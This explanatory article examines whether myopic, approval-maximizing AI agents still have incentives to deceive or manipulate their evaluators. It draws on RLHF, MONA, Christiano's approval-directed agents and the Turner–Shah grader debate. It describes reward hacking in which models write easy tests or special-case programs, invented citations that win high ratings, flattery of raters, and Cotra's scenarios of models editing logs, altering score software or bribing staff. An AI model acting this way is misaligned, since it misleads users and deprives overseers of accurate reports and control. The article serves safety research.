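# Manipulation and deception of evaluators by AI agents that maximize short-term approval

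## What a myopic, approval-maximizing agent is

An approval-maximizing agent is an AI system that picks whichever action will in fact receive the highest rating from whoever judges it. The agent is myopic, or short-sighted, when only the rating of its current piece of work counts toward its objective and later ratings count for nothing. Some researchers in AI safety regard short-sighted agents as a safer kind of advanced system, because an agent with nothing to gain from later ratings has no reason to carry out long plans against its overseers. It can still raise the current rating by misleading the person who gives it. (Paul Christiano's "approval-directed" agent is a different design, which picks the action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length.)

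### How scores become behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more frequent. Suppose an assistant answers questions for a bank's customers, and someone rates each answer from 1 to 10. The evaluator is whoever or whatever supplies the score, such as a customer, an overseer at the bank or a second AI model. Approval is the evaluator's rating of an answer or of a longer stretch of work. Training changes the assistant's policy, which is the rule that assigns a probability to every answer it might give to a question.

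In one common training procedure, the assistant writes several answers to the same question. Suppose it writes four, which receive marks of 4, 6, 6 and 8. The training algorithm subtracts the average, 6, from each mark, then adjusts the model so that the answer at +2 becomes more likely and the answer at −2 less likely. This calculation uses only the marks, not the reasons for them, so if the 8 went to a confident answer that was wrong, answers of that kind become more frequent.

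People cannot score everything a model writes in training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran 200 rounds of updates with 512 replies in each, or over 100,000 replies in total. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a second model in place of the human rater. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model typically gives each answer one score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer. A difference of 0 means 50%,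 a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, which limits how much the model can change to raise its score.

A reward model only approximates its raters' preferences, so an assistant can learn to score well on it without writing replies the raters would prefer. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model built on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model's score kept rising, while the score on a separate benchmark of counseling quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. AI judges score that benchmark too, but the decline also appeared with other judges. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and although one such opening is harmless, no psychologist had asked for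 it in most replies.

### Steps, episodes and the discount factor

A step is one action by the agent, and it ends when the agent receives a score or a response from its surroundings. An episode is the series of steps over which the agent's score adds up. If the bank's evaluator marks every answer separately, each answer is both a step and an episode. If the customer gives a single mark after a conversation of ten answers, the episode has ten steps. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) models conversations the second way. Each message from the agent is an action, the state is the whole history so far, and the reward stays at zero until there is an outcome, such as a solved customer problem.

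Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, so an episode doesn't always match a transcript. If a model checks its own work and receives a separate score for the check, the check is a new episode. An episode can also span many transcripts if their work contributes to one shared reward.

When an episode has several steps, the training objective has to set how much later scores count toward an earlier action. It usually does this with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm credits an action with r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the score for the action itself and r₁ is the score for the next one. For example, a customer asks an assistant about "the fee" on her account, which has several fees. If the assistant asks which one she means, it scores 4, because it hasn't answered anything yet, and then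 9 and 9. If it guesses, it scores 7, then 6 and 5. With γ at 0.9, asking totals 4 + 8.1 + 7.3 = 19.4 and guessing totals 7 + 5.4 + 4.05 = 16.45, so training favors asking. With γ at 0, only the first score counts, so training favors guessing, 7 to 4.

The two ways to make training myopic are to set the discount factor γ to zero and to end the episode early. Ending it early leaves no later scores to count, whatever the value of γ. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method of the same name, treats a discount factor of zero and a horizon of one step as equivalent.

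Ordinary RLHF on single replies is myopic because each episode ends after one reply. In the standard setup, as Lambert describes it, the next prompt comes from a stored dataset regardless of what the model has just written. The discount factor within a reply is usually 1, so the whole reply counts as one action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, notes that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent. An answer to one of the bank's customers therefore cannot raise the mark for the next answer.

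### One reply or one conversation

Developers also train on longer episodes. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of work on extended interactions with language models, describes how researchers have extended these methods from single replies to whole conversations. Baldo and colleagues tried both. In their longer version, the counselor model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, the reward model scored each one, and the average score was the reward for every reply. The reward for the first reply therefore depended on the later ones too, but not on anything after the fourth. A model trained this way is still myopic, but its horizon is one conversation instead of the single step of ordinary RLHF.

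An agent that looks only one step ahead can make a conversation worse. In an experiment in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), a model optimized for the rating of each reply gave answers that were individually acceptable but harmed the conversation over five turns. Language models played the users and gave the ratings, so the result illustrates how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it would affect real users.

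Longer episodes let an agent raise its reward with a wider range of strategies. An assistant scored once at the end of a conversation could use its first three answers to win the customer's trust, then rely on that trust to get a weak tenth answer accepted. If each answer is scored separately, the assistant gains from charming the customer early only if the charm itself earns a high score. Longer episodes also didn't fix the counselor model's problems. Its reward score and benchmark score still diverged, and some of the same habits returned, including asking several questions in one reply.

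### Why researchers want short-sighted agents

An agent that benefits from future scores also benefits from whatever secures them, which could include more computing power or control over the scoring system. A planned betrayal also depends on future gains. The agent behaves well while its overseers can correct it, giving up what it could gain from a small breach today, so that it can gain more by betraying them once they can no longer intervene.

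*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum essay, illustrates myopia with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it, while an agent that counts both episodes refrains because pressing would lose 9 overall. The essay treats refraining as the worrying behavior, because a deceptive agent also gives up reward now to get more later.

Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument. An agent has a "control incentive" over some quantity if it could do better by setting that quantity directly. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent this incentive over every later state and reward in the episode, whereas their short-sighted method gives it only over the current state and current rewards, including the overseer's approval. They acknowledge that an agent trained with their method still has an incentive to make a human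 rater think its action will turn out well.

The safety benefit of myopia depends on the length of the episode. If a model is rewarded after building a single piece of software for training other models, Redwood Research considers it unlikely that the model could irreversibly take power from humans before the reward arrives. If the model treats its whole deployment as one long episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. The analysis deals with idealized agents, and Redwood Research does not expect real models to have such clear-cut motives.

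### A myopic objective and a myopic model

A model may not follow the incentives its training creates. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one fragment of text at a time, yet produce coherent paragraphs. A model may also have picked up a "character" elsewhere in its training and pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. Conversely, a model trained on long episodes may act short-sightedly.

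Developers may not be able to tell from a model's behavior in training which kind of model they have. One agent might care about the score of the whole episode, and another only about the return on its present action. The two act identically when a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, which Redwood Research says is standard for language models.

An agent that cares only about the present episode might still refrain from pressing the button, which gives it 1 and the next agent −10. *Open Problems with Myopia* imagines a series of agents that reason alike and know it, so each can infer that its predecessor made the same choice it does. An agent that presses gains 1 but also receives −10 from its predecessor's press, so refraining leaves it 9 better off within its own episode. A commenter on the essay doubts this would happen in practice, because current training methods reward agents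 for defecting in such situations. The essay also acknowledges that nobody yet has a precise account of what it means for a model's thinking to be myopic. The term "myopic agent" is therefore best used for an agent that developers trained or built to maximize only the score of the current step or episode, which leaves open how any particular model will act.

### Deception and manipulation

Deception here means behavior that earns its score by causing a false belief, whether or not the system intends it. If the bank's assistant tells a customer that her transfer has gone through when it has not, and she gives it a 9 out of relief, the assistant has deceived her. Manipulation means influence that earns its score by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, with or without a false belief. For example, the assistant might answer badly and then beg the customer not to give it a 4 after such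 a pleasant chat. If she gives it an 8 because a 4 now feels unkind, the assistant has manipulated her, even if it told her nothing false.

An agent can maximize approval without intending to, because training makes whatever scored well more frequent, including habits that involve no thought about the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests as ones to skip, without ever reasoning about how it is scored. Other models do reason about it. One model in training was asked for a random odd number and could see a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. It considered the note and answered 4. But a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them, so its written reasoning is poor evidence of what it intends.

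Defining deception by its effect means that an honest mistake counts as deception if it earned the mark, which is not how most people use the word. The definition still seems worth using in a study of incentives, since the training update strengthens the mistake just as it would a lie.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the system's designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two types. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward through a combination of at least two necessary steps, none of which would be enough alone.

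One of their experiments produced both multi-step and single-step hacks. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and was scored on whether they were correct. It then wrote a program and was scored on passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gave the podcast host Daniel Filan a typical example. The task is to count something in a list, the only test is an empty list with the answer zero, and the program returns zero for every list. That program would fail a serious test, and the easy test brings little reward without the program, so the hack needs both steps. In the single-step hack, the model left the tests as they were and wrote a program with a special case that returned the expected answer for each test's input. The researchers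 suppressed this hack by penalizing long programs.

Lindner expects multi-step hacks to be the more severe problem in future systems trained over long horizons, and much harder to fix. More steps allow more strategies and can lead to situations that human overseers do not understand. If an agent is myopic over a single step, it has no incentive to plant an easy test for later use. Myopia over a whole conversation is less protective, because any hack that fits inside the conversation is still rewarded. Neither kind helps when the whole reward arrives within a single step, as with the special-case program, or when the bank's assistant agrees with a customer who is wrong and immediately gets its 9.

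## Why caring only about the current score still rewards misleading the evaluator

An evaluator's rating of an action is U = V + X, where V is the action's true value and X is the evaluator's error in judging it. True value means the rating she would give if she knew everything relevant. An approval-maximizing agent picks the action with the highest U, so it values a point of error in its favor exactly as much as a point of true value.

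Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant whether she will pay a fee for repaying her loan early, and then rates the reply. The assistant could answer that it depends on a clause in her contract and tell her where to look. It could tell her flatly that there is no fee. Or it could tell her there is no fee and cite a section of the bank's terms that does not exist.

| Answer | True value | Evaluator's error | Rating |
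|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Overconfident | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| Invented source | 3 | +6 | 9 |

The assistant picks the answer with the invented source, which is the worst of the three. The customer marks the candid answer down a little because it leaves her with work to do, and the false citation impresses her because she doesn't look it up. The assistant gains from misleading her because her error differs from one answer to another and the assistant chooses which answer she sees. If she instead overrated every answer by 2 points, the candid answer would come first with a 10, and the assistant would pick it.

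### How selection favors errors

The same thing happens, in a milder form, with an unbiased evaluator, whose errors average zero over all the answers the assistant could write. An answer can still rank first because it is good or because she overrates it, and the top answer usually owes its rank to both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the statistical version, in which an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased for an option selected because its estimate was the highest.

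*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a formula for the simplest case, in which the rating errors are random noise unrelated to value. The share of each extra rating point that reflects real value is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is the value, X is the error, and Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If values and errors have equal variance, an answer rated 4 points above average is typically 2 points better than average and 2 points overrated. If the errors have three times the variance, the same answer is typically 1 point better and 3 points overrated.

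Searching through more answers makes the overrating worse. Suppose values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) then gives an average overrating of about 0.7 points for the best-looking of 4 answers, 1.2 for the best-looking of 16 and 1.8 for the best-looking of 100. The chosen answer's real value rises by the same amounts, so a wider search still helps the customer in this case, though she gets less than the rating suggests.

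Whether selecting harder for high ratings keeps improving the answers depends on how often the ratings contain very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an agent that accepts only answers rated above a rising threshold. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) If extreme errors are rare enough and unrelated to value, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the accepted answers keeps rising. If extreme errors are common compared with extreme value, an extreme rating almost always comes from an extreme error, and the accepted answers are eventually no better than answers picked without looking at the rating. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that for some errors of this kind the rating can become negatively correlated with the goal.

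Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found scores that mostly looked like the harmless kind, with few extremes. That is reassuring about random noise, but their favorable result also assumes that errors are unrelated to true value, and they think this assumption fails in practice. It fails for the loan question, where the false citation raises the rating and makes the answer worse. An agent that searches harder for answers like this can lower the true value, even if no single error is very large.

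Some evidence suggests that real reward models have a problem beyond random noise. If noise unrelated to value were the only problem, the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* would make true reward rise whenever the reward model's score does. In the experiments, true reward eventually fell, much as the counselor model's benchmark score did. An agent's score can also overstate the quality of its work without any training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), AI judges without a reference solution scored 1,920 candidate programs, and keeping the best-scoring of 16 inflated the score relative to correctness. The inflation depended heavily on the judges' instructions, though, and strict wording could make them underrate the programs instead.

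### Adding a later step

Now suppose the assistant has one more option. Instead of answering the loan question well, it can use its reply to talk the customer out of checking its sources. She finds this odd and gives it a 6, but it raises her next rating from 9 to 13. (Ratings have no upper limit in this example.)

With a discount factor of 0.9, a far-sighted agent compares two totals:

- Invented source: 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 17.1
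- Talking her out of checking: 6 + 0.9 × 13 = 17.7

An agent that values future scores will give up 3 points now to gain 4 later if its discount factor is above 0.75. A myopic agent compares only the immediate scores, 9 and 6, and picks the invented source because it scores higher. Myopia removes the incentive to make the customer more gullible, but the agent still gains by lying now.

The general objectives differ in the same way. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the action that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, while one-step myopic training considers only r₀. Since r₀, the current rating, is still V + X, the evaluator's error counts in full. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, likewise argues that myopia alone is insufficient, because a short-horizon agent can still stumble on hacks that pay off immediately.

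A myopic agent might also make the investment by accident. If the customer had liked the advice not to check and given it a 10, the agent would have chosen the advice for that score, and the higher rating afterwards would have been a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they therefore cannot prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of long-term hacks. They still consider an agent that stumbles on a hack far less dangerous than one that searches for it.

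### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, on control incentives, makes the difference between the two objectives precise. The proof relies on causal diagrams, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses to work out what an agent could benefit from controlling.

The diagram for the bank's assistant is small. An arrow runs from the assistant's reply to what the customer believes about it, and another runs from her belief to her current rating. A further arrow runs from her current belief to how trusting she is next time, which in turn affects her next rating:

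- reply → current belief → current rating
- reply → current belief → later trust → next rating

An agent can have a control incentive over something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a score that counts toward its objective. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves this rule and applies it to a school. In that example, the agent can have an incentive to control test results and class attendance, but not student illness, because no path from its decision to the goal runs through illness.

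Both ratings count toward an ordinary agent's objective, so it can have an incentive to control the customer's current belief, her later trust and both ratings. A myopic agent's objective includes only the current rating. Its reply may still change how trusting she is next time, but it has no incentive to control this because her later trust affects only the later rating. It can still have an incentive to control her current belief, which affects the current rating. Theorem 3.1 extends this to any number of steps, showing that a myopic agent can have an incentive to control the current state and current approval, but nothing later.

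The truth of the answer is not on any of these paths. If the customer could check the bank's terms, an arrow would run from the truth of the answer to her belief, and the assistant could gain by being right. Otherwise, the assistant can gain only through her belief.

The theorem can show that myopia removes a control incentive, but not that one remains, because a control incentive requires a path in the diagram but a path doesn't guarantee one. For example, if a customer gives every reply a 7, the assistant gains nothing by misleading her. The result also depends on drawing the diagram correctly. *Agent Incentives* shows that if the diagram leaves out an arrow between two things when one affects the other, the analysis can miss an incentive.

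### No deterrence after the episode

An agent with no incentive to earn good ratings later also has no incentive to avoid bad ones, so it lacks one of the main reasons people stay honest. A human adviser who invents a source has to worry that the client will look it up next month.

Suppose the customer has an even chance of discovering the invented source before her next conversation, and that discovering it would lower her next rating from 9 to 4. Her expected next rating is then 6.5 after the invented source and 9 after the candid answer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the invented source earns a total of 9 + 5.85 = 14.85 and the candid answer earns 7 + 8.1 = 15.1. A far-sighted agent choosing between these two answers would be candid. A myopic agent would lie, because it ignores the next rating. Even certain exposure would not change its choice if the exposure came after the current rating.

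Deterrence has limits for the far-sighted agent too. If nobody ever traces a problem back to the overconfident answer, that answer totals 8 + 8.1 = 16.1, more than either of the others. The risk of discovery then deters the agent from telling the lie that leaves evidence, but not from giving an overconfident answer instead of a candid one.

Cold Takes' *Appendices* gives more drastic examples, accompanying AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra's essay on how training with human feedback could lead to an AI takeover. A capable model might edit the record of its actions before anyone reviews it, alter the software that stores its scores, or bribe an employee to change them. Developers who found out later would probably penalize the model heavily or start a bigger retraining project. Cotra thinks that prospect might deter a model that cares about something longer-term, but one that cares about short-term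 reward for its own sake might tamper anyway. She considers such tampering more speculative than softer ways of exploiting human biases.

How strongly the assistant is deterred from lying depends on when the episode ends. If it receives one score for a whole conversation and the customer looks up the source halfway through, the lie can lower that score. A longer episode therefore gives some protection against lies that people can quickly uncover, though it also gives the assistant time to win the customer's trust before lying.

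### Penalizing the lie later

Developers can revise a score after giving it. If an audit finds an invented source in a response that scored 9, they can change the score to −10 and train the model again on the corrected score. This works even on an agent that never looks ahead, because the training update makes low-scoring behavior rarer whether or not the agent anticipated the correction.

The audit deters invented sources only if it catches enough of them. If it catches a share p, their average final score is 9(1 − p) − 10p, or 9 − 19p, which drops below the overconfident answer's 8 when p is more than about 5%. The overconfident answer then becomes the best choice, and it still beats the candid answer unless audits also catch and penalize more than about 6% of overconfident answers. These rates are low for a lie that an auditor can recognize, but if no auditor can recognize it, p is zero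 and the penalty never applies.

In Cold Takes, Cotra gives a more pessimistic account of what a capable model would learn. She imagines a company that discovers its model has lied to an evaluator, changes the reward for that episode to a large negative number and audits other episodes for similar behavior. She expects the model to learn to avoid such acts only when humans could plausibly go back and penalize them. It would still be maximizing reward, but as finally recorded after all revisions. A successful trick is also reinforced immediately, and a later penalty may not undo that. Her argument is a prediction about a hypothetical future model that understands its own training well.

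Penalties of this kind also make the agent less myopic. If developers can revise a score for 30 days, anything that affects the revision during that time can affect the agent's score. The diagram gains arrows from later events to the score for the current action, and the control incentives that Theorem 3.1 had removed can return for that period. The agent now has a reason to avoid exposure, which it can do by being honest, but also by telling lies that are harder to trace or by influencing the people who might investigate them. An agent whose episodes last one reply is therefore not myopic in the sense the theorem requires if its developers keep revising scores for months. They may do this simply to make scores more accurate as new information arrives, not to punish the agent.

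The risk an audit creates depends largely on what the auditors examine. If they check whether a cited section exists in the bank's terms, the assistant can do little afterwards to change the result, because the terms are the same whatever it does. A score that depended on the customer's finances a year later would give it a reason to influence events during that year. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues warn against scores that depend on an action's consequences. When they used such a score in one of their experiments, multi-step hacking returned. The best compromise seems to be to audit the original answer using facts and people the agent can't influence. This restores some deterrence while giving the agent few new things to control.

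### Why immediate hacks may be less dangerous

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step, but they still regard replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones as clear progress. They argue that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences, and that hacks confined to one action usually do less harm.

The number of possible strategies grows very quickly with the number of steps. An agent with 10 options at each step has 10 possible single actions, but 10 billion possible sequences of ten. Many of the extra sequences interfere with the evaluation, for example by disabling a sensor before the evaluator relies on it. An agent scored on one step has to impress the evaluator in a situation it had no incentive to set up.

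Long plans also need preparation, which often looks strange. In the interview with Filan (2025), Lindner argued that an overseer can stop a scheme without recognizing it, just by finding a preparatory step a little odd and rating it below the normal alternative. The customer did this when she gave a 6 to the advice not to check sources. Under myopic training, that lower rating is enough to make the step rarer, because no later reward can make up for it.

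The potential harm is smaller as well. Developers choose the size of each step, so they can limit its effect. An agent that cares only about its current rating also has much less use for computing power and other resources that would help it secure later ratings. Farquhar and colleagues expect its hacks to produce useless behavior more often than dangerous behavior. For example, an invented source may cost a customer money without giving the assistant any more power.

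The loss of deterrence also has an advantage. Exposure after the episode doesn't affect a myopic agent's score, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. It gains nothing by destroying evidence, keeping its story consistent between conversations or cooperating with later copies of itself to hide what it did. Investigators who look into its lies afterwards should therefore find the evidence intact, and developers can then change the scoring, as Farquhar and colleagues did to suppress the special-case programs.

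Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that a highly powerful agent can still exploit approval feedback, but that myopic training significantly reduces the scope for doing so. The argument is convincing as a comparison with long-term planning, because an agent that lies for its next rating is plainly safer than one that also plans to take control of its ratings.

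The argument is less reassuring about the lies themselves. Farquhar and colleagues call it a pragmatic argument, and it requires developers to shrink each step until evaluators can judge it accurately. A step can be anything from a one-line reply to a long report or an entire program. For systems far more capable than people, the steps might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short. Limited harm per action can also add up. An assistant that plans nothing can still mislead 10,000 customers by inventing a source in 1% of a million conversations.

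Immediate hacks can also be hard to notice. A programmer can spot code that returns a stored answer for each test. Cotra observes that people would find tampering with logs or scores blatant and alarming, but may not recognize softer appeals to their biases as bad, even in plain sight. A customer who likes a confident tone has no obvious reason to suspect that the tone is why she gave a score of 8.

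## Does it matter whose approval is predicted, and when?

The customer in the loan example gave the invented source a 9 because she judged it on the spot. If she had spent a few hours with the bank's terms, she would have rated it close to its true value of 3, and the candid answer close to 8. An assistant that aimed for her considered rating would have no reason to invent anything. Since 2014, AI safety researchers have argued over whether anyone could build such an agent and how much dishonesty it would rule out.

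### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay on the technical explanation website Arbital, he imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

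Arthur predicts the outcome of a hypothetical process, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. In that process, Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers, hours to think and the benefit of hindsight. For an agent that can answer questions in plain language, Christiano suggests asking what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano prefers a few hours to a very long time because long reflection might change Hugh's priorities. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he lives in a simulation.

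Even a well-informed Hugh has to choose his scores carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best choice a score of 1 and every other choice 0, driving across has an expected score of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano's solution is for Hugh to give a very bad score for driving onto a bridge that collapses and to deduct only a little for needless caution.

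Christiano claims the design seems to "fail gracefully". If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would become careless, and people would soon notice. An agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. Christiano makes an exception for when Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. The loan example suggests that this exception is too narrow, because a superficial rater can reward concealment without meaning to, as she does when she likes the false citation because it looks like evidence.

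He also describes a version of Arthur who learns from examples to predict the ratings that Hugh occasionally enters for actions. He claims that this Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". Christiano contrasts him with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which would try to control the ratings it received, whereas Arthur only looks for the action with the best predicted rating now.

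The claim has a gap, which Christiano partly acknowledges when he notes that Hugh's later behavior depends on what Arthur does. If Hugh enters his rating after seeing the results, an action that persuades him to approve of it will have a high predicted rating, and Arthur will choose it without setting out to manipulate anyone. Christiano says he wouldn't use this version where the stakes were high.

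### Applying approval to the agent's own reasoning

Thinking for a long time doesn't remove every error either. Christiano concedes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions.

His remedy is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Before choosing an action, Arthur makes many smaller choices, such as which options to consider and which calculations to run. Under this remedy, he would make each one based on whether Hugh would approve of it, rather than on what best predicts a high rating. Suppose the bank's assistant considers testing fifty citations to find the one the customer is least likely to look up. Hugh would reject that step if asked, so the assistant doesn't run the test or find the citation.

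This blocks a deliberate search for Hugh's mistakes, if he understands the steps. But he can also misjudge a step. He might approve "Compare how clear and confident each draft sounds" because it looks like sensible editing, even though it favors the overconfident answer about the loan. Such errors should be rarer, since a single step is usually easier to judge than a finished answer. Christiano's argument that approved steps add up to approved behavior also assumes that Hugh's judgments are coherent.

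Christiano accepts that Arthur can't ask whether Hugh would approve of every step, because working out the answer takes further steps. At the lowest level, Arthur follows program instructions and simple rules of thumb that someone chose, or that he learned, because they tended to produce approved actions. An assistant that learned its rules from ratings could acquire a misleading habit, such as adding a section number to every answer, without anyone asking Hugh about it.

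Christiano warns in particular about building agents by treating candidates as black boxes and keeping whichever perform well. This gives developers little control over how the agent reaches its decisions, and an agent that maximizes reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere. He thought such a search was worrying but fairly unlikely. Training a language model on ratings of its finished replies is close to this kind of search.

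The remedy therefore works only where developers can observe the agent's intermediate steps and get sound ratings of them. Where they can't, it moves the errors from the answer into the habits that produced it. Christiano himself thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed reasoning inside it.

### Judging a plan before it changes the rater

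A separate line of argument concerns when the rater judges. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski starts from wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it gains from seizing whatever supplies the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. An agent can avoid it by scoring plans with its current reward function. A plan to rewrite that function so that it always reports a million then scores poorly, because the current function assigns no value to being rewritten.

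The hard problem arises when the agent's current function measures how much a human likes the result. The agent can then manipulate the human without changing its own code. Demski describes approval-directed agents as a way around this, because they make human judgment of individual actions part of how they choose.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modeled on the brain might behave, restated the idea in 2026. An agent can maximize the evaluation a person will give once its plan has run its course, or it can have the person as she is now judge the plan. Suppose the bank's assistant could choose among three plans for an employee who rates its work:

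| Plan | Rating after the plan has worked | Current rater's verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Give the candid answer | 7 | 7 |
| Brainwash the rater into giving tens | 10 | 0 |
| Cite an invented source as if it were real | 9 | 9 |

An agent that maximizes the evaluator's later rating brainwashes her. Using her current verdict instead prevents this, because she hasn't been brainwashed yet and the idea appalls her. But the agent then cites an invented source. This doesn't require changing her, because it exploits her existing belief that an answer with a precise citation is a good one.

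Her verdict on the invented source depends on what she sees. If the plan read "cite a section that does not exist", she would give it a 0. The assistant knows the section doesn't exist because it made it up, so a judge with access to everything the assistant knows would reject the plan. A judge who sees only the finished reply, or a description the assistant wrote to win her over, would not reject it. Using the current rater protects her judgment from being altered, but doesn't give her the information she lacks.

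Myopia also removes the incentive to brainwash someone over several months, but unlike approval given in advance, it leaves an incentive to manipulate her within a single step. A reply that frightens or charms the customer while she reads it can raise the rating she is about to give. If she had judged a full and truthful description of the reply beforehand, its effect on her would not have raised her rating.

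### A stand-in for the rater inside the agent

Byrnes names two obstacles to building such an agent, which match two problems Demski had raised. One is that a real person can't judge the agent's plans. The plans are expressed in terms of the agent's own world model, which people may be unable to read, and the agent might need billions or trillions of verdicts. Byrnes notes that even a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans per second. Developers would have to replace the human judge with a learned model of that person, which could differ from the person in ways nobody has noticed.

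The other obstacle is that the human's knowledge limits the agent's. Byrnes imagines a system inventing futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The overseer doesn't know what it means, so predicting her judgment accurately wouldn't reveal whether the plan is brilliant or nonsense. Demski described the same difficulty in terms of competition, since a system that plans ahead freely has obvious advantages over one that must satisfy such a judge. Christiano had proposed ways to give the overseer more help, but Byrnes doubts they would work for very powerful systems.

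Byrnes nonetheless thinks human pride shows that the basic arrangement can exist. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick might well impress the real Hugh later, but as soon as Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, and that makes the plan unattractive. Byrnes suggests that this feeling comes from an inborn reward in the brain that he calls Approval Reward.

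The example shows how an agent could care about someone's approval and still not want to get it dishonestly. The imagined Hugh knows what Alex knows, including that the plan is a trick, whereas the bank's rater had no access to the agent's information. Byrnes notes that other motives may outweigh Alex's pride, and he says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in debates about AI safety, replied that he suspects people already suffer from the cap on knowledge, since very gifted people go into mathematics, where others can check their work, more often than into philosophy or long-term strategy, where others can't. If humans haven't solved the problem, their example can't prove that it is solvable. He also thinks people in those fields seek approval from living colleagues far more than from an imagined hero. And if imagined approval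 diverges from what is good, he sees no feedback that would correct it.

Byrnes answered that he needs only a few people who sometimes act this way, since that shows a brain can do it. Some people keep to their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when they expect those closest to them to despise them for it. This answers the doubt about whether the motive exists, but not the doubt about correction, which is the harder one for an AI system. If developers never update the stand-in, its errors remain, but if they update it with the real rater's scores, it also learns to score highly whatever fools her.

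### Agents that look for the grader's mistakes

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that an agent aiming at a grader's output will look for the grader's errors. If so, a stand-in's errors matter more than they would if the agent ran into them only by chance. Turner gives the example of agents with an internal estimator of how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent that wants diamonds uses the estimator to choose between plans, while what Turner calls a "grader-optimizer" wants the estimate itself to be high.

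An agent that wants diamonds and a grader-optimizer might both consider studying the estimator for flaws that make it output enormous numbers. The agent that wants diamonds drops the idea because it leads to no diamonds, while the grader-optimizer has a strong reason to pursue it. Turner classifies approval-directed agents as grader-optimizers whose target is an idealized form of human approval.

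His argument relies heavily on training history. A businessman and an animal-welfare activist judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent years learning about different things. Rewarding an agent for high estimates likewise teaches it about the estimator, so it readily thinks of plans to exploit the estimator. An agent with a history of making diamonds might hit on such a plan by accident, but it hasn't practiced searching for one.

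Rohin Shah, who debated the argument with Turner at length, replied that every planning agent uses some predictive model's output to choose plans. The agent that wants diamonds relies on its model of the world to detect plans that would merely fool it. A grader could also detect plans that would fool it. If it examines each plan and gives a low score to any that would trick or replace it, an agent aiming for high scores may behave well. Shah also asked how developers would instill the safer motive, since the agent that wants diamonds would need training too. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimizer, and the two didn't reach agreement.

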